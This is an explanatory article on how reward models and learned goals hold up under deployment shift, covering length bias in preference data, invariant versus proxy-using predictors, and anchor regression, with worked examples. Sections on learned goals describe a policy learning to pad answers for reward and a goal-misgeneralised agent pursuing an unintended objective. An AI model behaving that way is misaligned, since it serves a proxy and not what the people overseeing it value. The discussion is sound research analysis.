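# Full invariance or bounded protection: how learned goals and reward models should withstand deployment shift

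## What does it mean for a reward model or a learned goal to survive deployment shift?

Developers often cannot write down what they want an AI system to do, so they let it learn from human judgements. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their verdicts, and a second system learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. Deployment shift is any difference between the training conditions and those in which people later use the system, such as different users, different topics, or text from a different author. A reward model or a learned goal survives the shift if it still tracks what people value under the new conditions, which depends largely on the features it learned to rely on in training.

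Answer length is the usual example. The annotators a developer pays to compare answers tend to pick the better one, which also tends to be longer because a writer who knows a subject has more to say. A model fitted to their choices will therefore reward length as well as quality, and in its training data long answers mostly deserve that reward. In the human comparisons behind *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of two ways to assess quality, the output that researchers had constructed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of cases. The human judges picked the better output only 66.9% of the time, so always choosing the longer one would have beaten them. That rule is useless where anyone can pad a poor answer.

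### Reward models

A reward model is trained on human judgements to score an AI system's outputs. Developers use it to train the system or to select among its outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard procedure, known as RLHF, in three steps. The developer first trains a language model that can follow a user's questions, then collects human preferences and fits a reward model to them, and finally optimises the language model against the reward model's scores.

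The preferences usually come in pairs, because comparing two answers is easier than writing an ideal one. To turn the comparisons into scores, developers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic model of choice. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores under which the annotators' actual choices were most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the data determine only the differences between scores, since adding ten points to every answer leaves the predictions unchanged. They also show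 that if the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, fitting the model is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Length can be one of those features, and it gets whatever weight best fits the choices.

Suppose a reward model learns to give an answer two points for getting the facts right and half a point for every hundred words. (The numbers are invented.) A typical pair in the training data has a correct answer of 400 words, worth 4 points, and a wrong one of 100 words, worth half a point, so the model ranks them correctly. But if the correct answer has 100 words and the wrong one has 600, they score 2.5 and 3 points, and the model predicts a 62% chance that people would prefer the wrong answer. If long wrong answers were rare in the training data, the developer may have had no warning of this. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward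 Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions explain the same set of comparisons, so the data alone may not distinguish a feature that people value from one that merely correlates with it.

Developers use the fitted reward model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the language model, called the "policy" in this role, to raise its average score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the version from before this stage. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In best-of-n selection, they leave the policy unchanged, have it write n answers to a question, and keep the one with the highest score. Both methods favor answers with features that raise the score, including extra length at half a point per hundred words, so both change the kind of answer the reward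 model has to score.

### Learned goals

A reward model is a function separate from the policy, and a developer can give it any answer and get a score. A learned goal is what a trained agent steers towards. An observer can't read it directly and has to infer it from what the agent does, especially in situations where different goals would lead to different behaviour.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes the intended objective, which is the reward the developer trains with, from the behavioural objective, which is the reward the agent appears to optimise. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably in pursuit of a different objective. Under the formal definition, the agent's behaviour in the new environment must look more like that of a goal-directed policy than that of an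 unoptimised one, which excludes agents that break down.

In the standard example, retold in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a video game agent receives a reward if and only if it collects a coin. During training, collecting the coin and reaching the end of the level went together, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, unlike in the length example, where the scoring itself was off. The main claim of *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) is that a system may pursue an unintended goal even when the specification is right, as long as that goal agrees with the specification during training.

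So a language model can end up padding its answers in two ways. The reward model may score longer answers higher, so that the policy is rewarded for padding. Or the reward model may be flawless, but the policy may still have learned to write long answers because the answers that earned reward in training happened to be long. Repairing the reward model helps with the first kind of padding but may do nothing for the second.

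In some systems, the learned goal and the reward model overlap. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the consequences of its actions and scoring them with an internal reward model. If that reward model is systematically biased, improving the agent's predictions can lead to worse outcomes, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. The learned goal of such an agent is at least partly a reward model, so the same question about features applies to it directly. The comparison is looser for other agents.

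### Shift as a change in a mechanism

Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies causes and effects, gives a more exact description of deployment shift than "conditions have changed." It represents a situation as a graph in which each variable arises from its direct causes through a mechanism. A shift changes one or more of these mechanisms and leaves the others as they were.

The length example has four variables: the writer, the answer's quality, its style (here, length), and the annotator's judgement. The writer affects both quality and length, and quality affects judgement. Length has no direct effect on judgement. The two are correlated in the data only because both depend on the writer. Experts wrote good, long answers, while hurried amateurs wrote poor, short ones. After deployment, a language model writes every answer, at whatever length is requested. This changes the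 mechanism by which the writer affects length, but not the mechanism by which quality affects judgement.

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, use a graph of much the same shape for a model that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. The images differ in style (text, orientation, colouring) because each hospital department has its own equipment and protocols. If nobody recorded the department, the model can learn an association between style and disease, which makes its diagnoses unreliable in a new department or when the equipment changes. They also describe a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia, which learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in that hospital because it tended to send them straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to admit, it would have dangerously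 marked those patients as low risk.

A stable feature is one whose relation to the target stays the same under the shifts considered. A shift-sensitive proxy predicts the target well in training, but its relation to the target may change in deployment. Length is a shift-sensitive proxy for quality in the example above, and there is evidence that its relation to approval varies with the setting. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that length was more strongly associated with people's ratings of chatbot answers than any other feature they measured, and that the association was stronger still in conversations on controversial topics. In mathematical reasoning, by contrast, standard reward models markedly favoured shorter answers in the experiments reported in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026).

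Length is a useful proxy because the reward model cannot observe quality directly. It has only signs of quality, such as whether the claims it can check are true, and while those signs are imperfect, length provides some of the missing information. If the model could observe quality, the graph implies that length would add no information about the judgement. Length is also easy to measure, whereas better signs of quality may require expert time.

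The phrase "under the shifts considered" matters because no feature is stable under every shift. Suppose 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones pass a quick fact check. If 90% of all answers are good, an answer that passes has a 96% chance of being good. If only 30% are good, that chance falls to 56%. The check is therefore a stable feature when writers only change their style, but not when the developer replaces them with worse writers.

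An invariant model uses only stable information, so its error is the same in every environment (set of conditions) considered. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) gives two conditions under which the direct causes of the target provide such a model. The change of environment must not act directly on the target, and it must not alter the mechanism that leads from the causes to the target. For a reward model, this means that people keep judging by the same standards. If users begin to read on their phones and want everything in two sentences, the judgement mechanism has changed, and even a model that was invariant to changes in writing style will be wrong.

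It is also hard to say what the reward model should target. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) assumes that human preferences stay the same when features like length change but the substance does not. This may not hold for real annotators. Chen and colleagues found that people perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, which could be a bias, or could be because longer answers often do contain more. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often favour detail and sometimes ask for it outright. If length affects annotators' judgements independently of quality, the causal graph needs an arrow from length to judgement, and a reward model that predicts judgements perfectly will still reward padding. It therefore helps to distinguish the judgement recorded in the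 data from the quality the developer wants.

In the analysis by Moya and colleagues, the harm from relying on a proxy depends on both how much weight the model has placed on it and how far the proxy's statistics move in the harmful direction after deployment. If the statistics don't change, the weight does no harm. Moya and colleagues also show that more data from the same training conditions will not remove the weight, because it reflects a real pattern in those conditions.

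### Average error and worst-case error

Whether to prefer the invariant model depends on whether one uses average or worst-case error across environments. Average error weights each environment by how likely it is. Worst-case error is a model's highest error over all the shifts one has decided to guard against. The two measures can lead to different choices, as in this invented example, where the entries show how often each model ranks a pair of answers wrongly.

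| Environment | Model that uses length | Invariant model |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 8% | 12% |
| Link between length and quality weaker | 10% | 12% |
| Link reversed | 30% | 12% |

The four-point gap between the models in the first row is the extra error that an invariant model makes under training conditions, compared with the best unrestricted model. If the developer expects the three environments 70%, 25% and 5% of the time, the model that uses length has an average error of 9.6%, lower than the invariant model's. If the chance of a reversal is 20%, and the other two environments have chances of 60% and 20%, its average error rises to 12.8%, higher than the invariant model's. Its worst-case error over all three environments is 30%, against 12% for the invariant model. If the developer rules out the reversal, its worst-case error falls to 10%, below the invariant model's 12%.

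The developer can accept the lost accuracy and require full invariance in the reward model and, as far as possible, in the goals that agents learn. Alternatively, the developer can keep the proxy where shifts should be small, since under small shifts even the proxy's worst-case predictions may be better than the invariant model's.

The second course assumes that somebody knows a shift bound, the largest shift that the method has to withstand. In the table, striking out the last row set this bound. Without a bound, the worst case for a proxy can be very bad. In a linear model that puts any weight on length, the squared error grows without limit as the lengths in deployment move away from those in training. A bound also has to specify what it covers, for instance that the link between length and quality may weaken by at most half. Getting that figure right does not protect a developer against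 a change in how much answers flatter the reader, unless the link between flattery and quality is bounded as well.

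## When does a shift-sensitive proxy predict better than an invariant model?

A shift-sensitive proxy improves predictions for as long as its link to the target stays close enough to what it was in training. An invented example gives "close enough" an exact meaning. Let V be the true value of an answer, on a scale where the average answer has a value of 0 and the variance is 1. A reward model cannot observe V, but it observes two cues:

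S = V + noise of variance 1

P = kV + noise of variance 1/4

S might be a rough fact check and P the answer's length, rescaled. The noise terms average zero and are independent of V and of each other. The strength of the link between value and length is k. In training k = 1, so length is a less noisy sign of value than the fact check. S is a stable feature because deployment does not change how it arises from V, whereas P is a shift-sensitive proxy because k may change once someone else writes the answers.

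### The two models in training

The standard way to combine independent noisy measurements is to weight each by one over its noise variance. S therefore gets a weight of 1 and P a weight of 4. Before it has either cue, the model's best guess is the average value, 0, and the variance around that guess is 1, so the guess counts as a third measurement with a weight of 1. The weights add up to 6, and the best prediction is

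(1 × 0 + 1 × S + 4 × P) / 6 = S/6 + 2P/3.

Its average squared error is one over the total weight, or 1/6. This is the unrestricted model.

The invariant model doesn't use P. Its weights add up to 2, its prediction is S/2, and its squared error is 1/2. The difference of 1/3 is the error added by requiring invariance. But the invariant model's prediction and error don't depend on k, so its error stays at 1/2 whatever happens to length.

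### What happens when the link changes

Suppose k changes in deployment and the developer keeps the trained weights. The unrestricted model's mistake on an answer is V − S/6 − 2P/3. Substituting the definitions of S and P turns this into

(5/6 − 2k/3) V − (noise in S)/6 − 2 (noise in P)/3.

The three parts are independent, so their average squares add up. The noise in S contributes 1/36 and the noise in P contributes 4/9 × 1/4 = 1/9, which gives

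squared error = (5/6 − 2k/3)² + 5/36.

The two models tie where this equals 1/2, or (5/6 − 2k/3)² = 13/36, which gives k = (5 − √13)/4, about 0.35, and k = (5 + √13)/4, about 2.15. The unrestricted model has the lower error between these two values. If the developer had data from the new conditions, they could fit a model with error 1/(2 + 4k²), by the same weighting rule. The last column of the table gives this error.

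| k in deployment | Unrestricted model | Invariant model | Model refitted for this k |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (link reversed) | 2.39 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0 (link gone) | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 (as in training) | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

So length can lose almost two thirds of its link to value before the developer would have done better to ignore it. If the link weakens further, the unrestricted model's error rises quickly. At k = 0, length is pure noise, but the model still gives it a weight of 2/3. At k = −1, the model's error is more than 2, whereas always guessing 0 gives an error of 1. A link that becomes too strong also increases the error, because the model then greatly overestimates the value of long, moderately good answers.

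The refitted model does as well at k = −1 as at k = 1, because length is just as informative when long answers are reliably worse as when they are reliably better. The harm therefore comes entirely from weights fitted to the old conditions. *GRIT* (2025), a paper on training classifiers to ignore unstable features, gives an upper limit on this harm that depends on the weight on the proxy and the size of the shift, the same two factors Moya and colleagues identified.

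The break-even range also depends on how precise the other evidence is. If the fact check were as precise as length, with a noise variance of 1/4, the invariant model's error would fall to 0.20 and the unrestricted model's to 0.11. The range in which length helps would shrink to about 0.53–1.97. A developer with better stable cues therefore gives up less by dropping the proxy.

A proxy can also go wrong without a change in k. If k stays at 1 but length becomes a noisier sign, the models predict equally well when its noise variance has risen from 1/4 to 1. If every answer instead becomes longer by the same amount, they predict equally well when the increase is about 0.87, which is less than one standard deviation of length in the training data.

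### Averages over environments

The developer will rarely know the new k, but may have an idea of how much it varies. Suppose k has mean 1 and standard deviation s across deployment environments. The unrestricted model's average error is then 1/6 + 4s²/9, which is lower than the invariant model's when s is below about 0.87. If k is normally distributed and s is 0.87, the unrestricted model predicts better in about two thirds of environments, but its larger errors in the rest make the two models' average errors about equal.

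If the developer expects the link to weaken, with an average k of 0.5, the tie moves to a standard deviation of 0.5. A developer who assumes the link is as likely to strengthen as to weaken, when it mostly weakens, will therefore keep the proxy too often.

The unrestricted model's worst-case error has no upper limit, whatever the standard deviation. Kania and Wit (2022) show in *Causal Regularization* that in linear systems where shifts can act on any feature, the same is true of every model except the causal one.

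### The general result

The example illustrates the results in the 2019 paper by Subbaswamy and colleagues for linear systems with normally distributed variables. The first is a proof that a stable predictor's squared error is the same in every environment, because it equals the variance of the target given the features the predictor uses, and that variance does not change.

The second result concerns regret, the difference between the stable predictor's error and that of the best predictor for the given environment. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the best stable predictor has zero regret when the unstable links have no strength. If a single unstable link becomes stronger without limit, the best predictor's error falls towards zero, so the regret rises towards the stable predictor's full error. In an example they plot between these extremes, regret grows as the link strengthens. In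 the length example, the invariant model's regret is 0 at k = 0, 0.33 at k = 1 and 0.44 at k = 2.

Enforcing invariance by dropping a proxy therefore reduces predictive accuracy most when the proxy is most informative. The researchers point out that a developer can generally estimate the strength of a link from data, and so work out which invariances would greatly reduce accuracy before enforcing them.

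Regret measures what is possible with hindsight, however, so high regret doesn't mean that the developer should have used the proxy. At k = 3 the invariant model's regret is 0.47, close to its maximum, yet the unrestricted model, keeping its training weights, has three times the invariant model's error. Subbaswamy and colleagues plot the same comparison for an example in which the unstable link has a strength of 5 in training. The unrestricted predictor beats the stable one over an interval around that value, but outside the interval its error climbs rapidly.

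### Adding proxies back

Since the stable predictor loses near the training conditions, Subbaswamy and colleagues propose starting from it and restoring the unstable features that are worth having. Their Algorithm 1 requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over the environments the developer expects. It works as follows:

1. Begin with the stable features only.
2. Draw many possible environments from the prior.
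3. For each unstable feature not yet included, estimate the average squared error across those environments if the model used it.
4. Add the feature that lowers the average most, and repeat until no addition lowers it.

The length example has only one feature. With the training weights and a prior centred on k = 1, the procedure would include length if the prior's standard deviation was below 0.87 and return the invariant model otherwise.

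The researchers tested the procedure in a simulation where the target affects a variable X through an unstable link. Another variable, Z, depends partly on X, and the stable predictor uses what is left of Z after subtracting the effect of X. They fitted the models to 10,000 training examples and gave the unstable link a normal prior centred on its training value. They then raised the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 4 in 50 steps and drew 1,000 environments at each step.

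The unrestricted predictor had lower average regret than the stable one for the narrowest 66% of the priors, those with a standard deviation below 3.1. Its highest error was larger than the stable predictor's for every prior. Algorithm 1 selects by average error, so its predictor had the same high worst-case error as the unrestricted one for priors with a standard deviation up to 3.3.

The 66% figure depends on which priors the researchers tried, and a grid running up to 10 would have produced a much smaller one. The more useful number is 3.1, about 60% of the link's strength in training. The unrestricted predictor can thus tolerate a lot of variation, although the prior assumes that the link is equally likely to move either way.

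The later journal version, *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms* (2022), is more cautious about priors, noting that it may be difficult to describe an "average" environment or to specify a reasonable prior over environments. It concentrates on unbounded shifts because failures in safety-critical settings have serious consequences and bounds are hard to specify accurately. The difficulty of choosing a prior is a weakness of Algorithm 1, whose output is only as good as the prior. But worst-case reasoning also requires judgement, since somebody has to decide which links can shift.

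### Bicycle rentals and sepsis

The 2019 paper also tests random forests, a non-linear method that averages many decision trees, on real data. Subbaswamy and colleagues used 17,379 hourly records from a bicycle rental scheme to predict the square root of the number of rentals from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. They treated the four seasons as environments, trained on each season in turn with the other three as targets, and repeated every split 100 times. The unrestricted model used all the weather variables. The stable model used only humidity and wind speed, which a search for invariant features had selected.

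| Squared error | Unrestricted model | Stable model |
|---|---|---|
| Source season (median) | 37 | 41 |
| Target seasons (average) | 51 | 58 |
| Target seasons (range) | 105 | 35 |

The unrestricted model predicted better in its training season and, on average, in the target seasons. But its errors in the target seasons were three times as spread out, and some were extremely large. Someone deciding how many bicycles to put out would probably accept this, since a bad day does little harm.

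However, the stable model is not truly invariant, because its error also varied by 35. The researchers suspect that weather affects rentals differently in different seasons, in which case the judgement of what is stable was wrong. They also ran the search for invariant features on held-out data from all four seasons, which a developer facing an unknown deployment would not have. When they switched the search to a different statistical test, it returned every feature. The data show the tradeoff but give little indication of how well a fully invariant model would have done.

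The journal version replaces the bicycle example with a medical task where the unstable link is better understood. The researchers predicted sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in 278,947 hospital visits that began in the emergency department. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when they are worried about a patient, so the order itself is informative, whatever the result, but ordering habits differ between hospitals. The researchers estimated the habit in their own hospital, varied its dependence on sepsis in 100 steps, and reweighted the real patients to imitate a hospital with each new habit.

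The researchers compared an unrestricted model with three stable models that kept different amounts of the laboratory data. All three stable models beat the unrestricted one once the shift was large enough to reverse the link between test ordering and sepsis. The stable model trained against the worst ordering habit had the lowest worst-case error, and its error hardly varied. Another stable model, which kept the test results and corrected for the ordering habit, had only a slightly higher worst-case error and did noticeably better in some of the other simulated hospitals, so the researchers thought it might be preferable on average.

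The ranking also depended on the error measure. It was based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Under log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the model trained for the worst case did worse than the one that corrected for ordering. A developer who has ruled out the unrestricted model therefore still has to trade off average against worst-case performance.

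The model that kept the test results also shows that making a model invariant can reduce accuracy less than dropping every feature a shift affects. In *Position*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in general. They call it "selective invariance", where a model excludes the unstable pathways and keeps the stable signal.

### Larger tests with non-linear models

Both experiments by Subbaswamy and colleagues use a single dataset. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains, such as different groups of people. For every task, they used published research and expert advice to label some features as causes of the target and a larger set as arguably causes. In the diabetes task, they counted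 education and past smoking as causes, but not high blood pressure, because diabetes raises the risk of it. They then trained models, including boosted trees and neural networks, on each set of features and tested them in held-out domains.

The models with all features had the best accuracy in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, in both the training domains and the new ones. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy in the new domains than the models restricted to causes. Five tasks had features that were clearly effects of the target, which are risky in theory. Adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domains in all five.

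These results are strong evidence against the assumption that a model with only causal features will transfer better to new domains. They are weaker evidence about an ideal invariant model, because the causal models were often poor. In seven of the 16 tasks they did little more than predict the most common outcome, and in two intensive-care tasks they used only five of 7,491 features. Models with the larger sets of arguable causes did better, but they never outperformed models with all the features either. In the eight tasks that allowed the comparison, methods that try to learn invariance from several training domains never outperformed standard models with the arguable causes.

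Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but dispute that its assumptions are realistic for data of this kind. Their own synthetic experiments confirmed that causal features predict better only after a strong shift. They offer a simple explanation for their other results. If the domains contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions, the best predictor in one domain is the best in all of them, and a developer should approximate it with every feature available.

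A shift-sensitive proxy may also predict better when a dataset records only some of the causes of a target. According to *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026), a model restricted to the recorded causes loses part of the signal and may not even be invariant, since a shift can act on the unrecorded ones. For instance, suppose in the length example that k stays at 1 but the fact check, the supposedly stable feature, gets worse, so that its noise variance rises from 1 to 4. The invariant model relies entirely on the fact check, and its squared error rises from 0.50 to 1.25. The unrestricted model also uses length, and its error rises only from 0.17 to 0.25.

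Another possibility is that standard methods do well on such data because most of the recorded features are causes of the target. *When Shift Happens* (2025) tested this in simulations with 50 features that varied the proportion of causes to effects. Standard methods still reached a higher share of the best attainable accuracy in new domains than methods designed for shift. The paper attributes this to confounding, meaning unrecorded variables that influence both the features and the target.

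These datasets mostly lack a link that reverses. Nastl and Hardt themselves name the pneumonia model, which learned a misleading pattern about asthma, as a case where causal methods should help. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tests reversals by building misleading shortcuts into three text datasets in three ways and inverting them in the test data. It compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for a representation of the data on which the same predictor is optimal in every training environment. Under training conditions, the invariant method was 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points less accurate. When the shortcut was inverted, it was 6.9 to 58.1 points more accurate across all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut type.

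Those figures allow a rough calculation. If deployment will either resemble training or invert the shortcut completely, invariance does better on average when the probability of inversion exceeds L/(L + G), where L is the performance it loses if deployment resembles training and G is the performance it gains if the shortcut inverts. This threshold is about 4% with the smallest loss and the largest gain, and about 63% with the largest loss and the smallest gain. All nine combinations fall within this range, which is too wide to give a developer much general guidance. The experiment corresponds to k = −1 in the length example, so it does not settle what happens when a shortcut only weakens.

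Some of the accuracy that invariant training loses may also be avoidable. *DivIL* (2025) used simulated data with stable features of different variances and found that two common invariant training methods learned some of those features much less well than others, a problem it calls "over-invariance". A method can throw away good evidence along with the bad, and its added error will then exceed the 1/3 that the length example implies. If the invariant model in that example gave the fact check only half of its proper weight, predicting S/4 instead of S/2, its error would be 0.625. The unrestricted model would then predict better until k fell to about 0.20, when length had lost four fifths of its link to value.

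## Can a model be trained to withstand shifts up to a chosen size?

A developer who expects the link between length and value to change by a limited amount can set a bound on the shift and train the model to minimize its worst-case error within that bound. Statisticians have worked out how to do this for average squared error in linear models, which predict the target with a weighted sum of the features.

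### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, use differences within the training data as a guide to future shifts. Their method needs an anchor, a recorded variable that influences the others but isn't influenced by them. Examples are the place or period in which the data was collected, or a sample's laboratory batch. For a reward model, it might be the source of each answer. The developer needs to know the anchor only during training. The choice of anchor determines which shifts the model will withstand, so a developer who wants a model to work in new places should use place as the anchor.

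The method works as follows:

1. Take a candidate set of weights and compute the mistake on each example, which is the true value minus the prediction.
2. Split each mistake into the part that the anchor predicts and the rest. If the anchor sorts the examples into groups, the predicted part is the average mistake in the example's group.
3. Average the squares of each part, multiply the anchor's average by a number γ (gamma), and add the two.
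4. Choose the weights that make this total smallest.

The total is therefore

penalised loss = average of (rest)² + γ × average of (part the anchor predicts)².

With γ = 1 the two parts count equally, and the method is ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a linear model. A larger γ penalises weights whose mistakes differ systematically between groups. As γ grows without limit, the method rules out any mistake that the anchor predicts, and the result is the causal model if the anchor affects the target only through the features and varies enough of them.

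The computation is easy. The developer centres every variable, splits each value into its group average and its deviation from that average, multiplies the group averages by √γ, and runs ordinary least squares on the result.

### A worked example

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the method with one feature X, a target Y and a hidden variable H that nobody records. The anchor A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

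X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

H and both noise terms have variance 1. Raising X by 1 raises Y by 1, so the causal coefficient is 1. But when X is high, H also tends to be high, which raises Y further. A model that predicts Y as bX can therefore gain accuracy in training by setting b above 1.

The mistake with coefficient b is

Y − bX = (1 − b)A + (3 − b)H + (1 − b)(noise in X) + (noise in Y).

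The anchor predicts only the first term. Since the terms are independent, the penalised loss is

(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + γ(1 − b)²,

which is smallest at b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). Ordinary least squares, with γ = 1, gives 5/3. Setting γ = 5 gives 9/7, and b approaches the causal value of 1 as γ grows.

Now suppose that in deployment an outside force adds a fixed amount t to X, so that X = t + H + noise. The squared errors of the three models become

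- least squares: 3.22 + 0.44t²
- anchor regression with γ = 5: 4.02 + 0.08t²
- causal model: 5

| Shift t | Least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| 1 (as in training) | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 4.35 | 5.00 |
| 2.24 | 5.44 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 7.22 | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 10.33 | 5.33 | 5.00 |

Least squares has lower error than the causal model until the shift is twice as large as those in training (t = 2). Anchor regression overtakes least squares at about t = 1.5 and stays ahead of the causal model until about t = 3.5. Under training conditions, the error of anchor regression is 0.44 higher than that of least squares, and the causal model's is 1.33 higher.

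### Why the penalty equals a worst case

The deployment error for any b is (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + t²(1 − b)², which is the penalised loss with t² in place of γ. A developer can therefore compute the error under a shift of √5, or about 2.24, from training data alone by setting γ = 5 in the penalised loss. For b = 9/7 this error is 4.43. Smaller shifts give smaller errors, so 4.43 is also the worst-case error over all shifts up to √5.

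Theorem 1 in the paper generalises this to any number of features in a linear system. The part of the mistake that the anchor predicts is proportional to the size of the anchor's effect. Making that effect √γ times as large multiplies its squared contribution by γ and leaves the rest alone. The penalised loss therefore equals the worst-case error over a set of added shifts, and the set contains every shift v for which

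vvᵀ ⪯ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ.

M is the matrix that describes how strongly the anchor moves each variable, and E[AAᵀ] is the average squared size of the anchor. ⪯ means that the inequality holds in every direction, so the squared shift in any direction may be at most γ times the average squared shift that the anchor caused in that direction during training. The protected size therefore grows with the square root of γ, and doubling it requires quadrupling γ.

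The theorem also holds at γ = 1, so ordinary least squares already has some robustness. In the example, it gives the lowest worst-case error over shifts between −1 and 1, the range the anchor covered in training. This may help explain why standard models did well in Nastl and Hardt's comparisons, if the new domains differed from the training domains no more than the training domains differed from one another.

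γ also corresponds to a probability. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that, for normally distributed data, anchor regression minimises a quantile of the error across values of the anchor. Setting γ = 5 minimises about the 97th percentile, and setting γ = 1 minimises about the 68th. But this assumes that deployment will draw its anchor values from the same distribution as training, and a developer worried about shift can't take that for granted.

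### What the guarantee leaves out

Anchor regression protects only against shifts in directions in which the anchor moved the training data. Suppose a developer collects answers from two sources, uses the source as the anchor, and finds that answers from one source are longer and have more headings. Anchor regression then protects against answers gaining length and headings in the same proportion as the difference between the sources. If a language model later writes long answers without headings, the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover that shift. Likewise, an anchor that never affected flattery gives no extra protection against a shift in flattery, however large γ is.

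An anchor can act directly on the target or on hidden variables, and the protection then also covers shifts in them. This helps because the causal model can do badly when a hidden cause shifts.

The guarantee also covers only added shifts, because it assumes that every link in the system keeps its strength. In the worked example, suppose that H starts to lower X instead of raising it, while the anchor varies as before. The error of least squares rises from 3.67 to 9.00. The error of anchor regression rises from 4.10 to 6.39, above the theorem's worst case of 4.43. The causal model's error stays at 5 because the effect of X on Y has not changed.

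Anchor regression suits a deployment in which every answer gets 200 words longer, but it isn't designed for one in which long answers stop being better.

Another gap is that the theorem is about squared error, while reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula. Kania and Wit mention later work that extends anchor regression to discrete outcomes, which would include the choice between two answers.

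### Noisy anchors

Often nobody has recorded the anchor itself. A developer might suspect that the writers' expertise drives the differences between answers but have only the experience that writers report. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, study what happens when such a noisy proxy takes the anchor's place in the penalty. (This proxy stands in for the anchor and is not a feature that the model uses to predict.)

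With a single anchor scaled to variance 1, anchor regression protects against shifts with a mean square of up to 1 + λ, where λ = γ − 1. With the proxy, the limit falls to 1 + λρ, where ρ is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the anchor, which is below 1 if the proxy has any noise. If half of the variance is noise, a developer who sets γ = 5 gets protection up to 3 instead of 5. In the worked example, the coefficient would be 1.40 rather than 1.29.

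A developer who knew ρ could correct for this by dividing λ by ρ. But Oberst and colleagues show that the training data generally do not determine ρ, because systems with different amounts of proxy noise can produce the same data but require different coefficients. Several anchors make the problem worse because the proxy may be noisier in some directions than in others. Raising λ until the least protected direction has enough protection then gives the others more than the developer wanted, which lowers accuracy.

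Two proxies solve the problem if their noise is independent. For example, the developer might also give each writer a short test. The noise in the two measurements is then unrelated, so any covariance between them comes from the anchor. Oberst and colleagues use this covariance to build a penalty, and prove that it gives the same worst-case guarantee as observing the anchor directly. Each proxy has to capture every direction in which the anchor varies. If one measures expertise and the other measures only how much time the writer had, they act as a single proxy with two parts, and the developer does not recover the original guarantee.

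One result in the paper favours full invariance. Under mild conditions, a model's errors are unrelated to the anchor exactly when they are unrelated to the noisy proxy, so one proxy is enough to check whether the model withstands shifts of any size. Noise in the proxy distorts only the intermediate settings, so a developer who wants protection up to a chosen size needs better measurements than one who wants complete protection.

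Oberst and colleagues also allow protected sets that are not centred on the training average. A developer who expects answers to get longer could protect mostly against longer answers and give up less accuracy guarding against shorter answers.

### Using differences between datasets

Kania and Wit do not use the anchor. Instead, they need one dataset from unshifted conditions and one from shifted conditions, and they penalise the increase in error between the two. If that increase is 0.08, a shift whose average square is five times as large as the one in the data adds 5 × 0.08 = 0.4 to the unshifted error. Their method does not allow for direct shifts of the target, so it would not cover a change in the standards people use to judge answers.

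Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, extend the idea to shifts in variance. Their method, Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients (DRIG), takes the lowest error in any environment and adds γ times the average amount by which the errors in the other environments exceed it. As in anchor regression, γ = 1 is ordinary least squares on all the data.

DRIG and anchor regression differ most clearly when the averages barely move. In an example by Shen and colleagues, the second of two training environments adds a random amount to the feature, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1. With γ = 5, DRIG protects against shifts in the feature with an average square of up to 3.1. By their formulas, the limit for anchor regression with the same γ is only 1.1, because its γ multiplies only the shift in the mean. With two training environments, anchor regression can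 protect against shifts only within a two-dimensional subspace, however many features there are. DRIG can protect against shifts in every direction if all the variables varied more in the second environment.

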